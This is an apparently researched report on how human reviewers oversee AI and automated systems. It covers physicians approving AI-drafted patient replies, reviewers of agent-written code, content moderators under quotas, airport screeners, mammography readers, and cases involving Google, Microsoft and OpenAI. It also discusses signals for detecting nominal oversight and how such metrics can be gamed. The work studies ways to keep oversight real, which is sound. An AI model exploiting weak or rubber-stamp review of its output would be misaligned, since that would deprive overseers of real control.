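Generated drafts raise a further difficulty, because the reviewer has to look for errors without knowing whether there are any. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied this using replies to messages that patients send their doctors through an online portal. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

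The medical reference service Epocrates reports that, in an experiment with 20 physicians, only five to seven dealt adequately with any given error in the AI's drafts. The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75 per cent of them considered the drafts safe, and 80 per cent agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload.

If those ranges describe the four faulty drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited, and at least four others must have edited it without adequately fixing the error. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have classed this second group as attentive.

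Evidence from real clinics is less reassuring than it first looks. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The edits alone don't show why. Clinicians may have been more careful with real patients, or may have ignored bad drafts before reaching the stage that Biro and colleagues measured. They may also have been shortening the text, since the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies.

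The pilots did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. A clinic that expects drafts to save time may also give physicians less time to check them, even though the drafts need checking to be safe to send.

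Biro and colleagues provide good evidence that physicians who approve drafts are a weak safeguard against errors in them. They did not measure how many errors the same physicians make when they write replies themselves, so the study does not establish that patients would receive worse advice overall.

### Designs that keep the reviewer thinking

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. The AI's answer then can't influence her first judgement, and any disagreement shows her where to look again. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first took no longer over the task, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Answering first made them more independent, but no better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed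 with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed themselves.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared several ways to stop people from quickly accepting an AI's recommendation. Some had to decide before seeing the recommendation, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An employer who adopted such a design might face complaints from the reviewers who needed it.

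Reviewers need less willpower when they see evidence instead of a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied people who check the factual accuracy of AI output. Raters relied on the assistant more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence, but relied on it too much when it also showed its label, explanation and confidence. The court assistant in the default-judgment study showed its verdict and supporting quotations together, so we can't tell from that study whether the quotations alone would have worked as well or better.

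The DeepMind team also combined the ratings of people and an AI according to how confident the AI was. The combination was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. This can happen when people are better than the AI at rating the claims it is unsure about. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, the AI might be confident about 800 and rate 95 per cent of those correctly, but rate only 60 per cent of the other 200 correctly. People might rate 82 per cent of the 800 correctly and 75 per cent of the 200. The AI alone would then get 880 right, and people alone would get 806. If people rated the 200 doubtful claims and the AI rated the rest, the total would be 910.

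This gain comes from choosing who judges each item, so nobody has to resist a wrong verdict. This approach works only if the AI is right more often when it is more confident. People never see the 40 claims on which the AI was confident and wrong.

EvalAI takes a middle course by showing arguments without choosing between them. It added about 32 seconds, or 16 per cent, to the median time. The same percentage increase would raise the 290 hours of review in the earlier example to about 336. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest reserving such help for cases in which the AI's confidence is low or the user disagrees with it. That would reduce the added time, but the AI's confidence may be quite high when it makes a near miss, the type of error for which EvalAI helped most.

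### Repeated exposure to hateful and false material

AI can also change the post itself before a moderator reads it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, built a system to spare moderators some of the distress of reading hate speech. It covers the name of the group under attack and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones written by a language model. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original words.

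Eighty people, 11 of them with experience as moderators, judged 100 Korean comments for a fictional news site. Half the comments were hateful. A control group of 20 saw the original text with key words marked. The other three groups of 20 saw the comments with targets covered, insults paraphrased, or both, with the option to reveal the original.

HateBuffer did not reduce fatigue or improve mood. All four groups finished the session more tired and in a worse mood than they began it, with no significant difference between the groups. Yet participants who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, and 75 per cent of those asked about paraphrasing agreed that it protected their well-being. In interviews, some said that it distanced them from the opinions they were reading. It may have protected them in a way that the questionnaires did not measure, or they may have thought well of the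 feature because it was obviously meant to help them.

Average accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent in every group, so the changes did not detectably reduce accuracy, though the study was too small to rule out a reduction. Participants who saw covered targets deleted 54 per cent of the hateful comments, compared with 62 per cent in the control group and 71 per cent among those who could reveal the original. With only 20 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a gap between groups in this percentage would have to reach about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance.

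The effect on time was clearer. The control group took about 18 minutes, while the groups with paraphrases took 25 to 26. Park and colleagues suggest that such friction can encourage more careful decisions. But if moderators had to meet the same quota, a system meant to protect them would leave them with less time for each comment or a longer day of reading hate speech. The lower severity ratings could also cause problems under a rule that depends on severity, because the moderator would be judging the milder paraphrase instead of the original comment.

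A different risk is that repeatedly reading false claims can make them seem true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested for it in 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators worked for TaskUs, which supplies moderation to technology firms and employed several of the researchers.

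The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 45.3 per cent of the new headlines as true and 48.5 per cent of the repeated ones. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, which the researchers report in relative terms as a 7.1 per cent increase. It was about the same for true and false headlines. One repetition had a small effect, but a moderator may see the same false claim many times.

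A second experiment with 239 moderators tested a remedy. Some moderators rated how accurate the headlines were, instead of how interesting, when they first saw them. For this group, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable. Larger experiments with the general public in India and the Philippines had already given the same result.

Whether people actually make the judgement seems to matter. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* finds that merely warning participants that some statements may be false does not significantly reduce the effect.

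How much moderators need the remedy is less certain. Their job already involves judging posts, which might protect them more than rating headlines for interest did. But a moderator who checks a post for slurs or nudity, or only confirms a filter's label, has no reason to consider whether the post's claims are true. Asking moderators about each post's accuracy would also take time, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether the protection lasts through months of work.

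### What short, observed studies can show

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. When researchers randomly assign people to two designs and know the right answers, they can attribute a large difference in accuracy to the design. EvalAI's 28-point advantage is therefore more informative than either percentage behind it. The percentages would change with harder posts or more experienced reviewers, but the ranking of the two designs is more likely to hold.

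The rate at which people catch errors is harder to apply to real work. Errors were common in the experiments, occurring in four of Biro's 18 drafts and in half the illegal posts for which XAI gave advice. A good commercial system might be wrong far less often, so its reviewers would have more reason to trust it and less practice in finding its mistakes. A session of an hour or two is long enough for a vigilance decrement, but too short for the habituation that can develop over months of work such as code review.

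Participants know they are in an experiment, which could bias the results in either direction. They may try harder because someone will mark their answers. Sekwenz and colleagues also paid a bonus of up to £2, on top of a base payment of £1.60, for correct categories and good explanations, whereas a moderator's employer may reward speed. But in a simulation, no patient receives the reply that a physician approves, so some physicians may have read it less carefully.

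The default-judgment study is unusual in comparing people in an experiment with staff doing the same work. In a random sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six that the court should have rejected for the defects under study, but it had rejected none on those grounds. Unaided students caught eight of 11 such defects. The students knew they were in a study, but they also had a checklist, recent training and up to ten minutes for each case, so observation is only one possible reason for the gap. Estimating the court's performance from the students' results would have greatly overstated the share of invalid claims it stopped in that sample.

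## Studies of reviewers at work

In laboratory experiments, people usually get worse at detecting rare targets within half an hour. The same decline should appear in jobs where people look for rare targets all day. Airports and breast screening programmes are among the few employers that record what these workers miss. Outsiders rarely see comparable records for moderators, so the best evidence on long shifts comes from people who examine luggage and mammograms.

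### Airport screening

To keep airport screeners attentive, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long they review X-ray images of cabin baggage without a break. When the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, a screener should normally review them for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, and must then spend at least ten minutes away from images, either resting or doing another job at the checkpoint. Screeners must also reject or rescreen any bag they cannot clear.

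*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 20-minute limit probably goes back to laboratory work like Mackworth's. The limit does not come from research on baggage.

Airports also show screeners artificial threats. Software inserts a prerecorded image of a forbidden object into the X-ray of a randomly chosen passenger's bag, and after the screener has decided, it shows her where the object was. This makes threats more common, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect, and lets the airport measure each screener's hit rate. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about one image in 45 contained an artificial threat. The test items in the Twitter audit were much rarer, at one tweet in 625.

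Buser and colleagues used these images to test whether screeners could safely work for longer. They randomly divided the staff of one checkpoint into two groups and analysed the results of the 41 people who completed at least eight sessions. Nineteen worked the usual sessions of about 20 minutes. The other 22 could work for up to an hour, but could stop earlier if they felt tired or could not concentrate. The study lasted 18 weeks and covered more than 436,000 images. The screeners with longer sessions detected 85.5 per cent of the artificial threats, and those with the usual sessions detected 85.7 per cent.

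These averages do not show that an hour is safe. The longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average, often because something else at the airport interrupted them, and screeners who felt tired could leave. In a survey at the end, 15 of the screeners said it became hard to continue after about 39 minutes, on average, and put the ideal length at about 32. Buser and colleagues therefore suggest sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, if other airports get similar results.

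Within a session, hit rates held steady when screeners had few or average numbers of bags to inspect, but fell over time when the load was high. Buser and colleagues describe a similar result that Meuter and Lacherez published in 2016, from another airport. When screeners there inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94 per cent to 92 after 20 minutes and to 87 after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled, from 6 to 13 per cent. There was no comparable drop at a slower pace.

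Buser and colleagues think the decline happened because busy screeners save effort by looking at each image more briefly and reporting fewer threats. If boredom were the cause, the decline should have been worst in quiet periods. As a session went on, their screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. The laboratory evidence that people become more reluctant to report a target also fits. But the airport's records do not show which of the rejected bags were harmless, so the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more reluctant to report threats or less able to distinguish them from harmless items.

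Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as session time, load, date and time of day combined. High load affected only about 15 per cent of images, so this airport would gain little overall by preventing it.

People's hit rate on artificial threats may also overstate how well they detect real ones. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an undercover operation in which airport staff missed more than 70 per cent of mock knives, guns and explosives. The testers may have hidden their weapons better than the software hides its images, and screeners may learn what inserted images look like. Test items are therefore good for comparing one hour or one working pattern with another, but a platform could not assume that moderators who catch 85 per cent of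 planted violations also catch 85 per cent of real ones.

### Reading mammograms

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in real work, out of hundreds on the subject. Their own is by far the largest workplace study, covering mammograms from 1,069,566 women who attended breast screening in England. Two specialists from a group of 360 independently examined each woman's images, and screening detected cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred.

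Specialists who read 200 women's mammograms in a row, which took most of them more than two hours, detected cancer at the same rate throughout. As the session went on, they recalled fewer women for further tests and so raised fewer false alarms. The recall rate fell from 4.66 per cent at the start to 3.69 per cent at the hundredth woman and 3.24 per cent at the two-hundredth. The average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

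The order of the cases does not explain this. In one half of the trial that supplied the data, the two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on. Fast readers choosing long sessions does not explain it either, because the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length.

The most likely explanation, in terms of signal detection theory, is that the specialists' sensitivity stayed much the same while their cutoff for recalling a woman rose. They began each session by recalling so many women that those they later stopped recalling had only minimal signs of cancer. A moderator who starts her shift by removing anything doubtful might improve in the same way, but if she starts by removing only the clearest violations, a higher cutoff would soon lead her to approve real violations.

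In Norway's screening programme, a rising cutoff for recall may have led specialists to miss some cancers. In an earlier study of 610,104 women there, summarised by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, specialists recalled ten fewer healthy women per thousand over the first hundred cases, but also 0.2 fewer women with cancer, or one lost detection for every 50 unnecessary recalls avoided. Other explanations are possible, such as specialists setting difficult cases aside for later.

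Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that breast screening services should drop limits on continuous reading and let specialists choose how long to work. Their evidence supports this for experts who set their own pace, rest when they like and know that a colleague will read the same images. Because these specialists could stop when they were tired, the study cannot show what happens when people have to carry on, and moderators with a daily quota have much less choice about when to stop.

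### Decision fatigue

After a break of 20 minutes or more, the English specialists began recalling more women again, though not as many as at the start of the day. A similar pattern in courtrooms made decision fatigue famous, the theory that every decision makes the next one harder, so people increasingly fall back on the easy or default answer. In 2011, Shai Danziger and two colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges ruled in favour of about 65 per cent of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that the rate returned to about 65 per cent after a meal break.

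Critics soon pointed out that the cases did not come in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who had worse chances, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that part of the drop could arise if judges sensibly avoided starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings took longer, so the last cases would then mostly be refusals. The judges may still have been tired, but it is impossible to tell from the rulings alone how much that mattered. A large 2025 study of healthcare records looked for decision fatigue and found none.

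A platform could easily mistake the effects of how work is ordered for fatigue, the error that critics found in the parole study. If moderators deal with quick posts first and leave complicated ones until later, their accuracy will fall over the day even if they never tire. To measure fatigue, the platform would have to randomise the order of posts or give two moderators the same posts in opposite orders, as the English trial did.

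### Approving code written by AI

A reviewer can also lose attention over months as she gets used to a system that is usually right. Programmers who check code from AI agents leave a public record of this work. An agent writes a change to a program and submits it as a "pull request", which a person then reviews. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They analysed 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025.

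Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved a larger share of items as they gained experience. The approval rate rose from 30.5 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6 per cent in the later half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth to 42.8 per cent in the last. Individually, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so.

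Yu and colleagues also found that reviewers' comments did not become vaguer or more repetitive, although the team had expected this to happen before approvals rose. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. Variety of vocabulary, references to specific code and the share of comments that asked for action all stayed roughly level. Where approvals and comments were linked over time, approvals changed first. A manager who read a sample of comments for signs of declining care would probably have found none.

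The rise in the approval rate from 30.5 to 36.6 per cent does not necessarily mean that reviewers became less careful. A perfectly attentive reviewer would also have approved more pull requests if more of them deserved it, and the agents may have improved. A general change of mood is unlikely, because reviewers did not become more lenient towards code written by people over the same months. Yu and colleagues say that the clearest test would be data on how many defects got through, which they did not have. Even at the end, the average reviewer approved fewer than half of the requests.

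In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in an agent's code, which let them count the ones people missed. In this laboratory study, 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with the same agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that an automatic check caught in two, and made an error that the check did not catch in the other two. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

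Participants fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

In most of the failures, participants had done more than the compulsory check. They did so in 65 of the 71 tasks, with steps such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, and their checks produced evidence of the error in 35. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

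In one task, the agent's code for a billing program ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, a content moderator who rereads an ambiguous threat three times is making an effort, but she may learn more by opening the message it answers.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with a failed check, but in one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an occasional test item would make a reviewer more attentive only for the next item or two.

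Feedback on several tasks at once may have helped more. Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before starting the other three, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed the right risks. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement. Their confidence stayed as high as before, so they had not become better at knowing when they had missed something.

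### Warning signs of nominal oversight

Review times might reveal that a reviewer has stopped checking properly, even when her confidence and comments do not. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest that employers look for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the material becomes more complex. They also recommend watching for reviewers who disagree with the system less and less, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. Theirs is a position paper that draws these proposals from other research, and they have not validated the signs themselves.

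In English breast screening, specialists' reading time dropped by a quarter over a long session, but they detected just as many cancers. The share of women they cleared rose only from about 95 to 97 per cent. At the busy airports, however, faster decisions did accompany more missed threats. A fall in review time is a reason to check a reviewer's work with test items, but it is not enough to conclude that she has stopped paying attention.

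Review times that stay the same as posts get longer are harder to explain innocently. A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute gets through 80 words in 20 seconds and needs two and a half minutes for a 600-word post. If she approves both ten-word replies and 600-word posts after 20 seconds, she cannot have read the long ones in full. Removals are different, because a threat in the first line may be enough to justify removing the post. An operator looking for this pattern should therefore count only approvals and compare posts by how much work they take to judge, since a short ironic remark can take longer than a page of plain text.

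Dissanayake and colleagues found some support for the idea that careful review takes longer. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although they must have spent some of the extra time on repairs. They also went without typing for 62 per cent of the time when they succeeded and 43 per cent when they failed. Software that counts keystrokes or mouse movements as engagement could therefore mark down a reviewer for stopping to think. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

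Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. A measure also tends to lose its value once people have a reason to manipulate it. A moderator who knows that short reviews look suspicious can leave each post open a few seconds longer while she looks at something else. If her employer's quota allows 20 seconds a post, flat review times may reflect the quota more than her attention.

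### Quotas and moderators' choices

Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student at the University of Queensland and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, interviewed moderators in India and used screen sharing to watch some of them work. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that the moderators' employers routinely gave them about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each, and expected high accuracy. The posts came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, and moderators had to apply long internal guidelines that platforms often treat as trade secrets.

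A quota of 1,500 items in eight hours gives these moderators 19 seconds per item if they never stop to eat or consult a colleague. If they followed the airport pattern of 20 minutes on and ten off, they would have 13 seconds per item. Their employer would have to cut the quota to 1,000 items to keep the 19 seconds. The current quota also works out to nearly twice the 100 tweets an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

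Moderators adapted to the target by choosing what took the least time. Chatterjee saw them pick items they could assess quickly and leave complex ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove posts they could have restricted instead. They also relied more on tools that remove flagged words or phrases, because this was faster than assessing the content themselves.

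That last habit can arise without misplaced trust in the software, though it looks like automation bias. A moderator may know that the tool misreads slang and still accept its classification because checking would put her behind on the day's target. Training her to recognise automation bias would not help, but she might check if she had another 20 seconds.

Chatterjee's evidence shows how moderators work more clearly than how much harm results. She watched their screens as well as interviewing them, so she did not rely only on what they chose to tell her. But interviews cannot establish how many wrong removals the extra steps caused, and other employers may set different targets. A platform could measure the effect quite easily by making both actions take the same number of steps and checking whether removals fall.

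The people she interviewed had low pay and limited training, and they rarely used whatever psychological support their employer offered. Many were recent graduates who hoped for a career in technology. Jobs were scarce, so they were unlikely to complain. This matters for oversight as well as for their welfare because, in the terms of Sterz and colleagues, a moderator who cannot object to her quota lacks some of the power to do the job properly, even if the interface gives her every option.

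The material may also harm reviewers. Participants in the HateBuffer experiment felt worse after one session of 100 comments. The Indian moderators had to review 15 times as many items every working day, although probably a smaller share were hateful. A drop in mood after one session does not show how months of such work would affect moderators, or whether it would cause mental illness.

### When the filter takes the easy items

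Better filters leave fewer posts for moderators to review, but those posts are harder on average because the filters mostly handle the easy ones. Whether the work gets lighter depends on whether the employer changes the moderators' targets.

Suppose a moderator handles 1,500 posts a shift. Of these, 1,200 are easy and take ten seconds each, and 300 are hard and take 55 seconds each, for a total of just under eight hours. A new filter settles five out of six easy posts, so easy posts make up 40 per cent of what remains. If her employer keeps the target at 1,500, she now gets 600 easy posts and 900 hard ones, which would take more than 15 hours at her old speed. She can meet the target only by halving the time she spends on each post. To let her take the same care as before, the target would have to fall to about 780.

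Her overall accuracy would fall too. If she judges 99 per cent of easy posts and 80 per cent of hard ones correctly, she would score about 95 per cent under the old mix and about 88 per cent under the new one, although she is no worse at either kind. An employer who missed this might conclude that the reviewers had got worse and that the software should take over more of their work.

The change can help attention in some ways. When a filter clears obviously harmless posts, violations make up more of the queue, and people find targets more reliably when targets are common. Moderators may also find hard cases more interesting than a long series of holiday photographs. But if the hard posts include the most disturbing ones, the moderator in the example sees three times as many of those in a shift, and gets less rest because there are fewer harmless posts in between.

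The reviewer also loses practice. Mitchell and colleagues link this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: as a machine takes over more of a job, the person who must step in when it fails gets less practice at the skills needed to do so. New moderators learn what a rule normally covers from plain cases, so a queue of only exceptions is a poor way to begin. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. A platform could do this by giving moderators some unfiltered posts to judge with the scores hidden.

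### Which working conditions help

Employers can change six conditions that might keep a reviewer attentive. The table ranks them by the strength of the evidence that they protect detection, from strongest to weakest.

| Condition | Evidence from other work | Evidence from content review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Detection fell over a session at two airports, but only at a high pace | Interviews and observation in India |
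| Session length and rest | Rest restores performance in laboratories; people who set their own pace at work show little decline | None from a comparison of session lengths |
| Feedback | Helped people find rare targets in one laboratory study; programmers improved after it, perhaps through practice | None on attention |
| Test items | Measure detection well; less evidence that they sustain it | Annotators in the Twitter audit had them, but no group went without |
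| Rotation | Airports combine it with rest, so its own effect is unknown | None |
| Authority to disagree | Mainly conceptual arguments about effective oversight | Indian moderators chose actions that took fewer steps |

Time per item comes first because studies at two airports found the same result in ordinary work, although neither randomly assigned the pace. A platform with a fixed budget for moderators would therefore do better to slow the queue than to add breaks and demand the same output. Adding breaks without lowering the quota makes moderators work faster, and screeners began to miss threats when the pace rose.

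Much larger studies have examined session length, but they give little support to a short fixed limit. Letting reviewers stop when they feel tired has better support, since both the English specialists and the screeners with longer sessions could do so. Shorter sessions may still be worthwhile for people who look at distressing material. In an earlier simulation, Buser and two colleagues found that screeners who worked for an hour without a break performed as well as those who took breaks, but felt more distress.

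Feedback and test items work best together, which is how airports use them. If a hidden test item only produces a score for the manager, the reviewer doesn't learn what she overlooked. Test items also need an undisputed answer. This is easy to ensure with an image of a gun in a suitcase, but planting a post that experts disagree about would punish moderators for reasonable judgements. Platforms can plant clear threats and known scams, but should maintain standards on irony or satire by having several moderators discuss cases.

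Rotation ranks low because rest did better than a change of task in Helton and Russell's experiment, and no one has separated the effects of the two in airports. Rotation may have other benefits for moderators, such as limiting how much violent material each person sees.

Authority to disagree comes last only because researchers have hardly tested whether it affects attention. Alertness is of little use without it. An airport screener can stop any bag she is unsure about for a colleague to search. A moderator who has 19 seconds to decide and a quota to meet usually needs a similar option, such as a single click that sends a doubtful post to someone with more time and does not count against her.

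Experiments on people who review content have mostly tested interventions such as accuracy prompts and softened wording, rather than quotas or session lengths. A platform could test different levels of either with a trial like the one at the airport, by randomly assigning moderators to groups, planting known violations in everyone's queue, and comparing how many each group caught. The aviation authorities allowed Buser and colleagues to run their trial on condition that they monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk. Moderators' errors are usually easier to reverse than a missed bomb, so safety is not a good reason for platforms to avoid such a test.

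## Cases in which a human was, or should have been, in the loop

Researchers need an employer's cooperation to test reviewers at work, but individual failures can become public without it, when a user goes to a newspaper, a government sues or the Oversight Board takes up an appeal. A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and shows the steps that led to it. It cannot show how often the failure happens, because a moderator who correctly overrules a filter rarely makes the news.

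To locate a failure, it helps to ask what the software produced, what a person saw and what that person could do about it. The answers usually show whether the cause was inattention, poor information, a bad rule or too little authority to act.

### Photographs for a doctor

On a Friday night in February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photographs to track the problem, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), which calls him only Mark. A nurse asked the family to send pictures for a doctor to look at before a video appointment the next morning. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which soon cleared up the infection. But Mark's phone had backed up the pictures to Google, which disabled his account two days after he took them.

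Google built the classifier in 2018 to recognise abuse images that are not yet in any database. After it flagged the photographs, a moderator would have checked them against the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said that reviewers had not detected a rash or redness. This suggests that somebody examined the pictures, and with some medical guidance, since Google had consulted paediatricians about conditions that might appear in such images. But Mark had noticed swelling, which a reviewer who had never seen the child might not recognise, and pain, which a photograph can't show.

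There is no sign that the moderator saw the nurse's request or the messages to the doctor, so she probably had little evidence beyond what was available to the classifier. The reporter, who saw the photographs, found the decision to flag them understandable. The photographs were innocent because of Mark's reason for taking them, which the images did not show.

Mark had once worked as an engineer on a tool for taking down videos, so he knew that such systems often have a human in the loop and assumed that this person would clear things up. He explained his son's infection on the appeal form. Google refused the appeal within days without giving a reason, and refused again when he later sent a police report that cleared him. Lack of context can explain Google's first decision, but it doesn't easily explain the refusal after the police report.

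In its explanation, Google also cited a video that reviewers had found when they searched the rest of the account after the flag. The video was six months old and showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark no longer had access to it but thought it probably showed a family morning that he had wanted to remember. A search like this can make a mistake harder to undo, because many parents have something in ten years of private photographs that would look suspicious to a person who already suspected them.

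The San Francisco police obtained everything in Mark's account and decided that no crime had occurred. In a similar case in Houston, a detective cleared another father after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. The police had far more context than the moderators, but no power over the accounts. The San Francisco investigator told Mark that he could do nothing about Google's decision. The investigator had struggled to reach Mark because the ban had cut off his email address and phone number.

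Police investigators decide whether somebody committed a crime, while a company may refuse a customer on weaker grounds. Federal law required Google to report what it believed was abuse, but the EFF, a digital civil liberties group, stresses that Google itself chose to destroy the fathers' accounts. The EFF blames both the algorithm and a failed human review. Google's motive may have been that refusing service is easier than working out which family photographs are appropriate, as Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suggested to The New York Times.

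One cannot tell from this case how often Google makes this mistake. In 2021 the company disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material, and the newspaper found two fathers whom the police had cleared. The error rate would be below one in 100,000 if they were the only users wrongly banned, whereas a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 2,700 such users. The two known cases are consistent with either rate, because people wrongly accused of child abuse have good reason to keep quiet.

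Google has since introduced a fuller appeal process. According to its support page, users can appeal twice, and a reviewer considers the second appeal together with any new information. If an appeal succeeds, Google restores the account. A user in Mark's position would have a clearer way to submit a police report. But people were already involved in his case, so the new process will help only if reviewers give such evidence more weight than they did in 2021.

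### A food bank for tourists

In August 2023, Microsoft published an article recommending 15 things to do in Ottawa. The third was the Ottawa Food Bank, a charity for people who cannot afford enough to eat. The article advised tourists to "consider going into it on an empty stomach". Rachael Wilson, speaking for the food bank in CTV News' *Microsoft removes article recommending 15 things to do in Ottawa*, called the line insensitive and insulting to the people who use food programmes.

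Microsoft removed the article and denied that software alone was to blame. A spokesperson told MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site, that the cause was "human error" and that no "unsupervised AI" had published the piece. The company told The Verge, in a statement reproduced by Types Digital (2023), that the text came from "a combination of algorithmic techniques with human review" and not from a large language model. Its news service, Microsoft Start, was already advertising "human oversight" of its algorithms, according to Engadget's *Microsoft retracts AI-written article advising tourists to visit a food bank*.

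Unlike the moderator of Mark's photographs, a reviewer of this article would have had enough context. Anyone who read the entry and knew what a food bank is would have seen the problem, and deleting it did not require applying a difficult rule. Either the reviewer read the entry without taking it in, or nobody read it. "Human review" can also mean that somebody approved a list of attractions, or a template, before the software assembled the text. The remark about an empty stomach would suit a restaurant, so a stock phrase may have ended up in the wrong entry. Microsoft's explanation is too vague to decide between these possibilities.

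The phrase "human error" also shifts the blame in the way Green warned about. Microsoft used it to answer the charge that it let a machine publish unchecked, without saying how many articles the reviewer had to approve or how long she had for each. The byline was "Microsoft Travel", so no named person was accountable for the article either. Microsoft had laid off journalists from its news service in 2020 to replace them with AI, and a small remaining staff might have had little time for each article, though that is only a guess about this one.

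Language models now write many drafts of this kind, and they are less likely than the earlier software to recommend a food bank to tourists. The errors that remain are harder to find, like the references to papers that do not exist or the faulty replies that physicians approved. A quick read would have caught the food bank, but it would not catch the wrong opening hours in a fluent paragraph.

### The ChatGPT account that OpenAI banned but did not report

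In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the secondary school. Police found her dead at the school, apparently by suicide. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Canada's national police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, only after the shooting.

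An automated system at OpenAI flagged posts in which Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. This account comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that relied on anonymous sources, summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which relays the same investigation, reports that some of the employees saw the posts as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but management decided against it.

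OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. The company told CityNews that the activity had to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). Press accounts describe the conversations only in general terms, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI applied its threshold correctly.

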